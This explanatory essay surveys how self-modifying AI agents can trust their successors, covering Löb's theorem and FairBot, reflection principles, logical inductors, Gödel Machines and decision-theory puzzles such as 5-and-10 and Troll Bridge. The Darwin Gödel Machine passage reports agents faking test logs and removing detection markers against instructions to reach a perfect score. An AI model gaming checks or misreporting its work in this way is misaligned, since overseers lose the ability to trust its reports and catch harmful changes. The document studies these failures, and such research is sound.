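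FairBot can cooperate with an opponent that isn't an exact copy of it, such as a FairBot written in another programming language. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it does cooperate with a program that always cooperates, which is a weakness because it could safely defect.

A real program can search only through proofs up to some length of k symbols. In 2019, Andrew Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for this case. It implies that two FairBots cooperate once k is large enough. Levine recounts that in July 2026 the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking a list of open problems, and Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a first formalisation in the proof checker Lean, covered nine programs.

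Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, then proved the bounded theorem in Lean for PA with names for the two actions. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines. About 96,000 of the lines establish that if a sentence has a proof of a given length, the system can prove that such a proof exists without using too many more symbols. Critch had assumed that the length of this second proof grows in proportion to the length of the first. Duclaux and colleagues proved only that it grows no faster than the 16th power of the first proof's length, which is enough because the argument applies this step only to proofs far shorter than k.

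They also studied a reversed FairBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. With long enough proofs, the results are:

| Opponent | FairBot | Opponent's move |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects |
| Another FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Reversed FairBot | Defects | Cooperates |

The last result settled an open problem. In the chosen proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The reversed program therefore mirrors every FairBot decision, so the two must choose opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the reversed program cooperates.

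The reversed program defects against its own copy, even though it sounds more generous than the original. If "both defect" has a proof, both copies find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Another program in the library defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". A proof of that sentence would make the program defect, which would make the "if" part false and the whole sentence true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable, and the program defects against everyone, even a program that always cooperates. Agents that choose by proving things about their own actions can go wrong in a similar way.

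### How long the proofs must be

The Lean proof shows that there is some length beyond which two FairBots cooperate, but it doesn't compute that length, because one step uses a theorem that guarantees a proof exists without giving its size. Levine lists as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of φ can need, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols. If the answer were a modest multiple of k, programmers could give FairBot a realistic search limit, but if it grew too quickly, FairBots would cooperate only in theory. Levine suggests starting with a weak system and two particular programs, and tabulating the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

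Another open question is how many symbols PA needs to prove that a search for a contradiction will fail. For any fixed n, PA can prove that no proof with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, by checking them all. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols, so a shorter method would be useful. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof must have at least n^ε symbols for some ε above 0. Duclaux and colleagues don't know of any result on whether about n symbols are enough. A short proof would help the cautious agent a little, by letting it trust a successor that uses only short proofs, at least about accidents that a short calculation would reveal.

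*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* also introduced PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second condition lets PrudentBot exploit programs that cooperate with everyone. To show that FairBot meets this condition, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot will find no proof that the defecting program cooperates. This requires the consistency of PA, which PA itself cannot prove. The original PrudentBot therefore checks the second condition in PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent, and it cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

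The bounded PrudentBot uses the same proof system and the same length limit k for both tests. It can cooperate with its own copy only if the system can prove, in about k symbols, that no contradiction has a proof of about k symbols. Otherwise both copies defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve other programs in the library, and the other nine depend on questions of this kind.

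## Trusting later beliefs without proof

Löb's theorem stops the cautious pump agent from proving that its successor's proofs are sound. But people rely on their later judgement without such a proof. For example, a mechanic who will inspect a pump's seal tomorrow plans to act on the opinion she forms then, because she will know more.

### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this attitude into a rule, the reflection principle:

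$$P_{\text{now}}(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = r) = r$$

If the mechanic learned that she will give A a probability of r tomorrow, she should give it that probability now. Suppose she thinks the inspection is equally likely to leave her 90% or 10% confident that the seal is worn. She should then be 50% confident today (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%). Her probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

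The reflection principle fails if an agent expects to forget something. William Talbott gave an example in 1991. Suppose you are eating spaghetti tonight, as you do one night in ten. A year from now you won't remember this meal, and you will assign a probability of 10% to having had spaghetti that night. Under the reflection principle, you should be only 10% confident of it now, even though you are eating it.

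David Christensen's example, from the same year, was a drug that makes people sure they can fly. Someone about to take it might know that in an hour they will be 99% confident that they can fly. The reflection principle requires them to be 99% confident already.

Van Fraassen had defended the principle with a betting argument, in which a ticket pays a dollar if you can fly. Before taking the drug, you would gladly sell the ticket for 1 cent. An hour later you would buy it back for 99 cents, losing 98 cents whether or not you can fly. Christensen replied that a bookmaker can do the same to a married couple who disagree, by buying from one and selling to the other. The loss shows that two sets of beliefs conflict, but not which set is wrong, and in the drug case it is the later one.

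### Later selves worth deferring to

In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues looked for a rule that identifies which experts, including later selves, deserve deference. They start from the observation that the reflection principle can also fail without forgetting or drugs, because a good expert can be unsure what its own opinion is, or should be.

Suppose the mechanic is 50% confident today that the seal is worn. Here are two ways that her opinion tomorrow might depend on the truth:

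| | Her confidence in "worn" if it is worn | Her confidence in "worn" if it is new |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful inspection | 90% | 20% |
| Misleading inspection | 20% | 80% |

After the helpful inspection, she will be 90% confident that the seal is worn only if it really is. If she learned today that she will be 90% confident, she should become certain that it is worn, so the reflection principle gives the wrong answer. Tomorrow she can't make the same inference, because she won't know exactly how confident she is.

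A popular repair, New Reflection, tells her to adopt the opinion her later self would have after learning what its own opinion was. This gives the right answer for the helpful inspection, but it also lets her defer to the misleading one, because a later self that learned it was 20% confident would work out that the seal was worn. If she acted on tomorrow's opinion as it stood, she would lose every even bet about the seal.

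Dorst and colleagues propose a test based on decisions. You should defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather let the expert choose than choose for yourself now. The helpful inspection passes and the misleading one fails. Forgetting and the drug fail too, since nobody would leave a bet about tonight's dinner to someone who has forgotten it. They prove that this test is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

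$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}_{\text{later}}[X] \ge t\big] \ge t \quad \text{for every quantity } X \text{ and number } t$$

If you learn that your later estimate of X will be at least t, your estimate now should be at least t. This condition must hold for quantities such as profit, not only for the probabilities that sentences are true. In one example, a gamble pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on which of three situations is real. The expert might hold any of three opinions, and the gamble has a positive expected payoff under each. A person deferring to the expert still expects to lose 0.26 on the gamble, even though their probabilities meet the condition for every true-or-false question.

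You can reasonably defer to a forecaster on a single question even if she is somewhat miscalibrated. Suppose she announces a 20%, 75% or 95% chance of rain equally often, and it then rains 10%, 70% and 100% of the time, respectively. When she announces 75%, you should believe 70%. But suppose you had to decide, before hearing her forecast, which of you would choose whether to take a bet on rain. Whatever the odds, you would do at least as well on average by letting her choose.

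### Probabilities that refer to themselves

A reasoner needs a way to think about its own probabilities before it can trust them. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied a reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence in a language, including sentences about those probabilities. They required that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

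$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P(\text{“}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{”}) = 1$$

The reasoner therefore knows each of its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not exactly. Some assignment of probabilities provably meets this requirement and obeys the laws of probability.

The small remaining doubt prevents a contradiction in cases like the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below one half". Any value except one half leads to a contradiction, as with the machine that asked a reflective oracle about itself, so the probability must be exactly one half. A reasoner that knew the exact value would conclude that the sentence is false, but this reasoner can only narrow the value down to an ever smaller range around one half.

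This result gives no method for computing the probabilities. It also concerns what the reasoner knows about its present beliefs, not whether it expects its later ones to be good.

Logical inductors, whose prices for sentences no efficient trader can exploit, do have a form of trust in their later opinions. Garrabrant and colleagues proved it for any sequence of sentences φₙ that a polynomial-time program can write down. Let f(n) be some day after day n, which a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n). Choose a threshold pₙ and a margin δₙ above 0 for each day, both also efficiently computable. Let wₙ be 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, and 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, rising in a straight line in between. Then

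$$\mathbb{E}_n[\varphi_n \times w_n] \;\gtrsim\; p_n \times \mathbb{E}_n[w_n]$$

Here φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and 𝔼ₙ is the inductor's estimate on day n. The sign ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by 𝔼ₙ[wₙ] shows, roughly, that the inductor assigns the sentence a probability of at least p, conditional on its later price being above about p. This is Total Trust for true-or-false questions. The division is reliable only if the inductor considers a high later price reasonably likely, because otherwise the shortfall may be as large as the terms themselves.

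The threshold has to be gradual because of sentences like "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be at most 50 cents". This sentence is false if the later price is above 50 cents, so with a sharp threshold at 50 cents, the inductor would know that a high price meant a false sentence. The later price ends up extremely close to 50 cents, so a gradual threshold gives such cases very little weight. With a margin of one cent, a price of 50.01 cents has a weight of only 0.01.

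Like the other guarantees for logical inductors, the theorem holds only in the long run. It also covers only the inductor's beliefs, not its actions. A successor might assign good probabilities to every sentence about the relief valve and still open the valve at the wrong time, because it has a different goal or chooses badly. And the theorem applies only to later beliefs produced by the same algorithm, whereas an agent that improves itself may want to replace the algorithm.

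### Agents with no reason to rewrite themselves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues deal with actions directly. In their account, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Roughly, such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before its latest observation.

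In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. The first theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on the agent's outward behavior. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. No theorem of this kind could hold without such an assumption, because someone might pay agents to rewrite their code. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every choice in advance, so the agent never has to trust its later self.

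Another version chooses one response at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one in three chance that its other self presses green, it will press red. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself. The second theorem therefore assumes that these failures never occur, which comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

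In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. It knows that it will later take the action with the highest expected utility, but not which action that will be. Given several further assumptions, it again never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that the agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out is at least as high as if it already knew the best choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Another is that each modification changes only one response and can't lead to further modifications, which excludes the long chains of successors that made the problem important. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent making a change that it considers equally good.

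They would like to extend the result to agents with limited computing power by giving them the beliefs of a logical inductor. This is difficult because updateless agents depend on their earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They suggest extra conditions that might help and conjecture that a theorem would follow.

Demski has since given these questions of decision theory a lower priority. The research profile *Abram Demski* describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing progress in AI. The aim is to learn when the first should trust the second. The same goal appears in *what comes with cheap math*, which adds that an answer would give some idea of when repeated self-improvement goes well or badly.

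### Hardware faults and bugs

Zhu's account of self-trust also included hardware faults and software bugs. Theorems about ideal reasoners don't cover these, because they assume that the reasoner's program runs as written and is the one intended.

In a 2003 election in Schaerbeek, Belgium, a voting computer gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes. Officials noticed only because the candidate had more votes than was possible. The error was exactly 2¹² votes, so a single bit most likely flipped, perhaps because of a cosmic ray, and no proof about the counting program would have prevented that.

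Engineers protect against random faults with redundancy. If each of three computers independently gives a wrong answer one time in a thousand, at least two of them will be wrong only about three times in a million. But redundancy doesn't protect against a shared bug. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, the main and backup guidance computers ran the same software. Both shut down when the same number grew too large, and the rocket broke up within a minute of launch.

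### Rewriting only on proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that replaces its own code only when it finds a proof that making the replacement now gives a higher expected utility than carrying on as before. The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and whatever is known about its surroundings. The replacement can change any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

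Carrying on as before could include finding a better replacement later, so a proof that passes the test also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and its starting search method. The machine doesn't always have to calculate the two utilities. For example, it might prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the new code, without knowing how much reward either version would earn.

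The theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. If they are, a machine of this kind can't prove it. The axioms also have to be true. If they state that an instruction always adds 1 to a counter and the chip sometimes fails to do that, the proof doesn't apply to the actual machine. Schmidhuber suggests giving the hardware axioms probabilities, but somebody then has to measure how often the chip fails.

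The machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove is one. For an AI system built on a language model, that rules out almost all improvements. For example, a new tool for searching through code might help such a system or confuse it, and nobody knows how to prove which.

### Rewriting on test scores

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with an experiment. Its agent is a Python program that uses a language model with fixed weights to edit files and run commands. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and shows it the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks. The agent proposes and makes one change to its own code, and the system tests the new agent.

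The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor agent may lead to good ones. High-scoring agents with few offspring are the most likely to become parents. In one run, the score fell twice on the path to the best agent, at rounds 4 and 56, before recovering.

After 80 rounds, the scores had changed as follows:

| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
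|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairing real software) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (several programming languages), 50 tasks | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

When many agents are tested on a few tasks, the top scorer has usually been a little lucky, which may explain why the second score on Polyglot is lower than the first. But most of the improvement seems real. The agent that did best on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never practised, while the first agent scored 14.2%. When a newer language model replaced the original, the changes raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%.

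In one comparison, the first agent made all the changes, instead of each agent changing itself, and progress soon slowed. In another, the system kept only the latest working version, and a bad change made later improvements harder.

Test results could also mislead the system. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which took part in the work, describes an agent that was supposed to test its code but instead wrote a false log showing that the tests had run and passed. The agent later read this log and treated its changes as properly tested. Zhang and colleagues found that this tended to happen when the language model had a very long input.

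They then used the system to look for a way to stop agents inventing test results, giving each agent a score of up to 2 for not doing so. To detect invented results, they inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, and checked whether the model's own text imitated those markers. One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Another scored 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, but it had removed the markers, against explicit instructions, so the check could no longer detect invented results. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and cheating was more common when they didn't hide it.

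Later systems have changed how candidates compete and what they can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants rather than by its own score alone, and Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its tools while working on a task. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents share experience. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that chooses parents and maintains the archive, and the agents couldn't alter it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a successor called Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. This allows more kinds of improvement, but a mistake in that procedure can affect every later change.

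### A thousand changes in a row

Suppose engineers follow 1,000 changes made by such a system and find that none did harm. By the same reasoning as for the pump that ran for 300 hours, they can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful changes is below about 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 changes does harm is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The true rate could be far lower. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, after 1,000 harmless changes the chance that the next 1,000 are all harmless is 1,001/2,001, or about a half. To be 95% confident that the total risk over 1,000 changes is below 1%, the engineers would need to see about 300,000 harmless changes. A participant in the discussion of Zhu's essay made the same point, that each change can seem worth making even though the policy of making all such changes ends in disaster.

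Shah's reply, that an AI can undo a change for the worse, applies here too. Undoing a change is easy because the archive keeps every earlier agent. If 0.3% of changes are harmful, 1,000 changes include three harmful ones on average. If later checks catch 90% of these in time, the chance that at least one gets through is 26%, or 3% if they catch 99%.

However, restoring an earlier version helps only with harm that somebody notices. The agent that removed the markers had the highest possible score, so nothing prompted the system to go back. People found the problem by reading the record of code changes, which they could do for two changes but probably not for a million. Zhang and colleagues also ran every agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where mistakes couldn't spread. Restoring old code would not undo what an agent had done outside the sandbox.

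Shah doubted that any fixed procedure for self-modification would work well, because it would be either too lax or so strict that nothing ever changed. The two machines come close to these extremes, but a system could combine their approaches. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving an agent a part it can't modify, which can evaluate and halt the rest. If that part were as small as the seL4 kernel, engineers might be able to prove that it always halts an agent that fails its tests. They would still have to learn from experience whether the tests catch harmful changes.

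## Why implication and conditional probability fail as guides to action

An AI system deciding whether to rewrite its own code has to compare rewriting it with leaving it alone, although it will do only one. For the other, it needs an action counterfactual, a statement of what would happen if it took an action it won't take. Two obvious ways to express this are an implication ("if I do this, that happens") and the probability of an outcome given the action. Both can fail once the agent knows enough about itself, even in a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

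### Five dollars or ten

Suppose the agent is a deterministic program that knows its own code, cares only about money and will take the ten. "I take the five" is then false, and an implication with a false premise is always true. So "if I take the five, I get nothing" is true, and so is "if I take the five, I get a million dollars". If the agent can prove that it takes the ten, it can prove both implications too.

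Conditional probability fails differently. An agent that is certain of taking the ten gives the five a probability of 0, so

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{five}) = \frac{P(\text{outcome and five})}{P(\text{five})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

which has no value. A standard Bayesian agent can't avoid the problem by staying unsure, because it is certain of every logical truth, and what its own code does is one of them.

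So far the agent has lost nothing, since it takes the ten anyway. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people can be in this position without harm. Someone who knows she will take the ten might make the strange prediction "I'd have to be blind to take the five", but she still gets the ten. An agent could also take the five and make a strange prediction about the ten.

### A valid proof for the worse bill

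Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that ends up taking the five instead of the ten. It spends a long time searching for proofs in PA of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".

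| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S has a proof | Assumption |
| 2 | The agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y | It searches for long enough |
| 3 | The agent takes the five | Its code |
| 4 | "If it takes the five, it gets 5" is true | The five is worth 5 |
| 5 | "If it takes the ten, it gets 0" is true | By step 3, the premise is false |
| 6 | S is true | Steps 4 and 5 |

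PA can derive all this from the code, so it proves that if S is provable then S is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S itself. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

What PA proved is true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and so any implication that begins "if the agent takes the ten" is true, whatever payoff follows. Demski and Garrabrant call a proof like this spurious. Searching for longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more certain to find the proof. The proof brings about what it proves, just as a proof does when two FairBots cooperate.

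This program is biased towards the five, because finding a proof can only lead it to take the five. A less biased program would search for any proof of what each bill yields and take the bill with the higher proven yield. Its choice depends on which proofs it finds first. If it searches short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the proofs of the bills' actual values are very short.

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (updateless decision theory) shows that this isn't a general solution. His agent receives proofs from another program and acts on any that it has checked. Suppose a long calculation determines the value of the larger bill. The genuine proof has to include the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it and so may be much shorter. If the calculation gave 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right bill. An agent's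 good choices are therefore weak evidence that it evaluates its options properly.

Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, observes that the cautious agents of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff act on proofs but are safe, because they need a proof only about the action they go on to take, and for that action the premise is true. But such an agent doesn't compare its options, so if it accepts any proof of getting at least 4, it may take the five instead of the ten.

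Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best one available. They are more likely to take a default action unless they find a better one. Fallenstein shows that this design brings the vulnerability back, because the agent needs a proof about the default it is about to reject. The program above is an example, and its default is the ten.

Demski and Garrabrant use the example of an agent choosing between banknotes because nothing in it is hidden or difficult. If the agent picks the wrong one, the failure must come from the way it represents the action it doesn't take.

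### Acting against the proof

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair known as playing chicken with the universe. Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. A sound system can't contain such a proof, because the agent would make the proof's conclusion false.

This rules out the spurious proof. PA can easily prove "if I take the ten, I get 10". If it could also prove "if I take the ten, I get 0", it could prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent would find that proof and take the ten, so PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, it can prove only the real payoffs.

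To apply the rule in full, the agent has to know whether a proof exists among infinitely many candidates, which no program can always determine. In the idealised version, the agent consults an oracle that can. The oracle has to be stronger than the agent's own reasoning, because PA can never prove that the answer "no proof exists" is correct. That would amount to proving PA consistent. The agent therefore can't prove that it will get past the first step or that it will take the ten. People who assume that PA is sound can predict both.

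*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a similar method that starts with the best outcome and works down. The agent first checks whether any action provably yields 10. A proof that taking the five yields 10 would make the agent take the five and get only 5, so a sound system has no such proof. There is an easy proof that taking the ten yields 10, so the agent takes the ten without considering any pessimistic claim about it.

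*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyzes agents that have an oracle and know the order in which they check the possible payoffs of each action. Such an agent accepts the first payoff it can prove for each action, then takes the action with the highest accepted payoff. It takes the five if it first checks whether the five gives 5 and the ten gives 0, but it takes the ten if it first checks whether each gives 10. Benson-Tilsen proved that checking the highest possible payoff first for every action is the only order that guarantees the best choice whatever the true payoffs are. This amounts to playing chicken, because any action the agent could prove it won't take would look like the best one.

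Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unappealing. The agent sabotages its knowledge of itself, and nobody has shown that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule also doesn't protect the agent when it judges other programs. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program whose possible outputs, "high", "medium" and "low", are worth 3, 2 and 1, but whose code always outputs "low". Someone looking for the program's best output can prove that it never outputs "medium", and therefore that if it did, the result would be worth 3. Depending on the order of the search, the method may recommend "medium". The method also needs a proof of what an action leads to, and there may be no such proof when outcomes are random.

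### Leaving room for doubt

An agent might know its code perfectly and still be unsure of its hardware. Every action then has a probability above 0, so conditioning on an action no longer means dividing by zero, but the resulting conditional probabilities can still be poor guides to action.

Suppose an agent nearly always takes the five. It takes the ten only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and the damage also leads to later mistakes that lose it 100. Its expected payoff given that it takes the ten is 10 − 100 = −90, against 5 for the five, so it goes on taking the five. The −90 is accurate for the rare occasions when the agent takes the ten. But taking the ten is a result of the damage and would not cause any. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent reasoning this way would pay a large sum to have itself reset, on the assumption that it takes the best action.

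Logical inductors, whose probabilities are market prices, have a related weakness. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, imagines a trader that starts with most of the wealth and bets that the ten will pay nothing if the agent takes it. The bet is cancelled whenever the agent takes the five. The trader's money sets the price, which leads the agent to take the five, so the bet is always cancelled and the trader never loses anything. The agent can go on taking the five forever without breaking the rule that defines a logical inductor. A participant in the discussion described this as something like a worst-case analysis, needed because it is hard to work out what a logical inductor will usually do. The example therefore shows that the guarantees allow the failure, but not that it is common.

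### What random exploration teaches

The natural response is to make the agent sometimes act at random. If it does this once in every thousand choices, it sometimes takes the ten and sees that it is worth 10. The trader loses its bets, and the agent comes to take the ten almost every time.

The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat exploring as a separate situation and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that whenever the agent is too sure which action it will take, it should take a different one, which is a probabilistic version of the "playing chicken" rule. Exploration is also dangerous when an agent's choices have serious consequences. An agent that acts randomly once in every thousand choices will take about a thousand random actions over a million choices, and a single one might be fatal.

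Even where mistakes do little harm, an agent can learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if it could get away with it. Suppose the job pays $100 a night, and the guard could steal goods worth $500. The interviewer refuses anyone whose normal policy is to steal but overlooks a random theft once in a thousand nights. On those nights the agent makes $600 instead of $100, with no bad consequences, so its records give it strong evidence in favour of stealing. If it acts on that evidence, stealing becomes its normal policy, the interviewer sees this in the code, and the agent earns nothing.

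The agent's data are correct, but they come from thefts that nobody could predict. Garrabrant describes the same failure in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate the agent. The opponent can't foresee a random defection, so each one benefits the agent, and the agent learns to defect. The opponent then learns to predict defection, and both end up worse off than if they had kept cooperating.

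### The troll under the bridge

An agent that explores or plays chicken sometimes acts for a reason other than expecting a good result. *Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) uses this in a problem based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a river by a bridge, which is worth 10, or by wading, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses the bridge while its logic is inconsistent, a troll underneath will blow up the bridge, an outcome worth −10.

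Suppose the agent reasons in PA and looks for the best outcome first, so it would avoid the mistake in the two-banknote example. In a simple version, it crosses if PA proves "if I cross, I get 10", and otherwise wades. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C has a proof, and the agent crosses | Assumption |
| 2 | PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10" | The agent crosses only on such a proof |
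| 3 | PA proves that the agent doesn't cross | Steps 1 and 2, since it can't get both 10 and −10 |
| 4 | PA proves that the agent crosses | PA can check the proof in step 2 and follow the agent's code |
| 5 | PA is inconsistent | Steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | The agent gets −10 | The troll blows up the bridge |

So if C has a proof, then crossing leads to −10, which is what C states. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves C. The agent concludes that crossing would destroy the bridge, so it wades. But PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, so the troll would have left the bridge intact.

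### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent was right to refuse to cross. The reader reasoned that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove that, so the bridge will blow up.

Demski accepts that an agent which acts only on proof can't be blamed for staying off a bridge it can't prove safe, but objects to the agent's reasoning. The agent is certain that crossing would end in disaster when it should be unsure, and it reasons as if taking a few steps could make arithmetic inconsistent.

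Another reader argued that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But while the agent is still deciding, the reader said, it should consider only what its crossing would cause.

Demski compares the agent's reasoning to that of a chess player who sees that giving up the queen forces checkmate in four moves. The player then thinks that only bad players give up their queens, that a bad player would bungle the next four moves, and that the move must therefore be a mistake. The first reader replied that this reasoning can be sensible, since a player who has been blundering all day should be wary of brilliant sacrifices. Demski conceded this but maintained that the reasoning is circular if the move looks bad only because the player expects to make mistakes later, and the player expects those mistakes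 only because the move looks bad.

The case against refusing to cross is much stronger for an agent that weighs risks. In Demski's second version, the agent has probabilities that respect every proof. It takes whichever action has the higher expected payoff and wades if they are equal. It also plays chicken, which means it crosses if it ever gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

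Suppose again that C has a proof. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. So C is true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem again gives a proof of C. The agent is now certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses, however confident it was in its logic beforehand. With 99.9% confidence, an ordinary expected-value calculation would value crossing at 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. The agent's choice to wade is hard to defend as caution, because it would still wade if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

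The first proof depends on what the agent does when it finds no good argument either way, so it might not apply to a program with a different default. Demski answers that the troll can be adapted to punish crossing for whatever bad reason the new program allows. Defenders of proof-based agents consider the problem unfair. It is contrived, and Demski doesn't expect to meet it in practice. He uses it to test theories that are supposed to work everywhere.

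Exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge under an agent that crosses at random. A logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting a reward of 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again. A simpler learner that doesn't reason about proofs can learn to cross and keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes the resulting tradeoff. An agent that goes along with any proof about what it will do is vulnerable to spurious proofs. One that is willing to defy such proofs avoids this problem, but it can fail at Troll Bridge if it also assumes that whatever provably follows from an action would happen if it took that action. Demski would drop this assumption and let the agent learn the consequences of its actions from experience, even where this conflicts with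 a proof. An agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges could then expect to cross this one safely.

A reader complained that this means ignoring conclusive evidence. Demski replied that the conflict is only hypothetical, because the step from "C is provable" to "C is true" fails for an agent that might cross anyway, so the proof never appears. But a troll that counted disagreeing with a proof as a bad reason to cross would blow up the bridge under this agent too.

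### Can an agent predict what it is deciding?

Decision theorists had debated for decades whether an agent should assign probabilities to its own actions. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision theory should contain no such probabilities. Isaac Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning a person can't treat a choice as open and also estimate how likely she is to make it.

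One argument for this view comes from betting. Suppose a woman choosing between the two bills can first buy a ticket that pays $1 if she takes the five. The ticket is worthless to her, because she would rather have the ten than $6. A ticket that pays $20 if she takes the five is worth up to $15, because she would then take the five and collect $25 instead of $10. If these prices measured belief, her probability of taking the five would be 0 according to the first ticket and 75% according to the second. The prices reflect what she would do once she had each ticket.

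James Joyce replied to Levi in 2002 that this shows only that bets are a poor way to measure people's beliefs about their own decisions. In his view, people need these beliefs to act deliberately. The beliefs are unusual because they are self-fulfilling, and they play no part in justifying the choice. Yang Liu and Huw Price argued in 2019 that Levi's claim has a valid core and that some of the disagreement is about terminology.

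If Spohn and Levi are right, the agent has no probability for taking the five, so it never has to divide by a probability of 0. But it still needs to know what would happen if it took the five, and it needs another way to work this out because it can no longer calculate it as a ratio. A program that has its own code may also be able to work out what it will do, even if it shouldn't. Nesov's rule can be seen as a way of enforcing the ban on assigning such probabilities, since it makes it impossible for the program to predict its own action.

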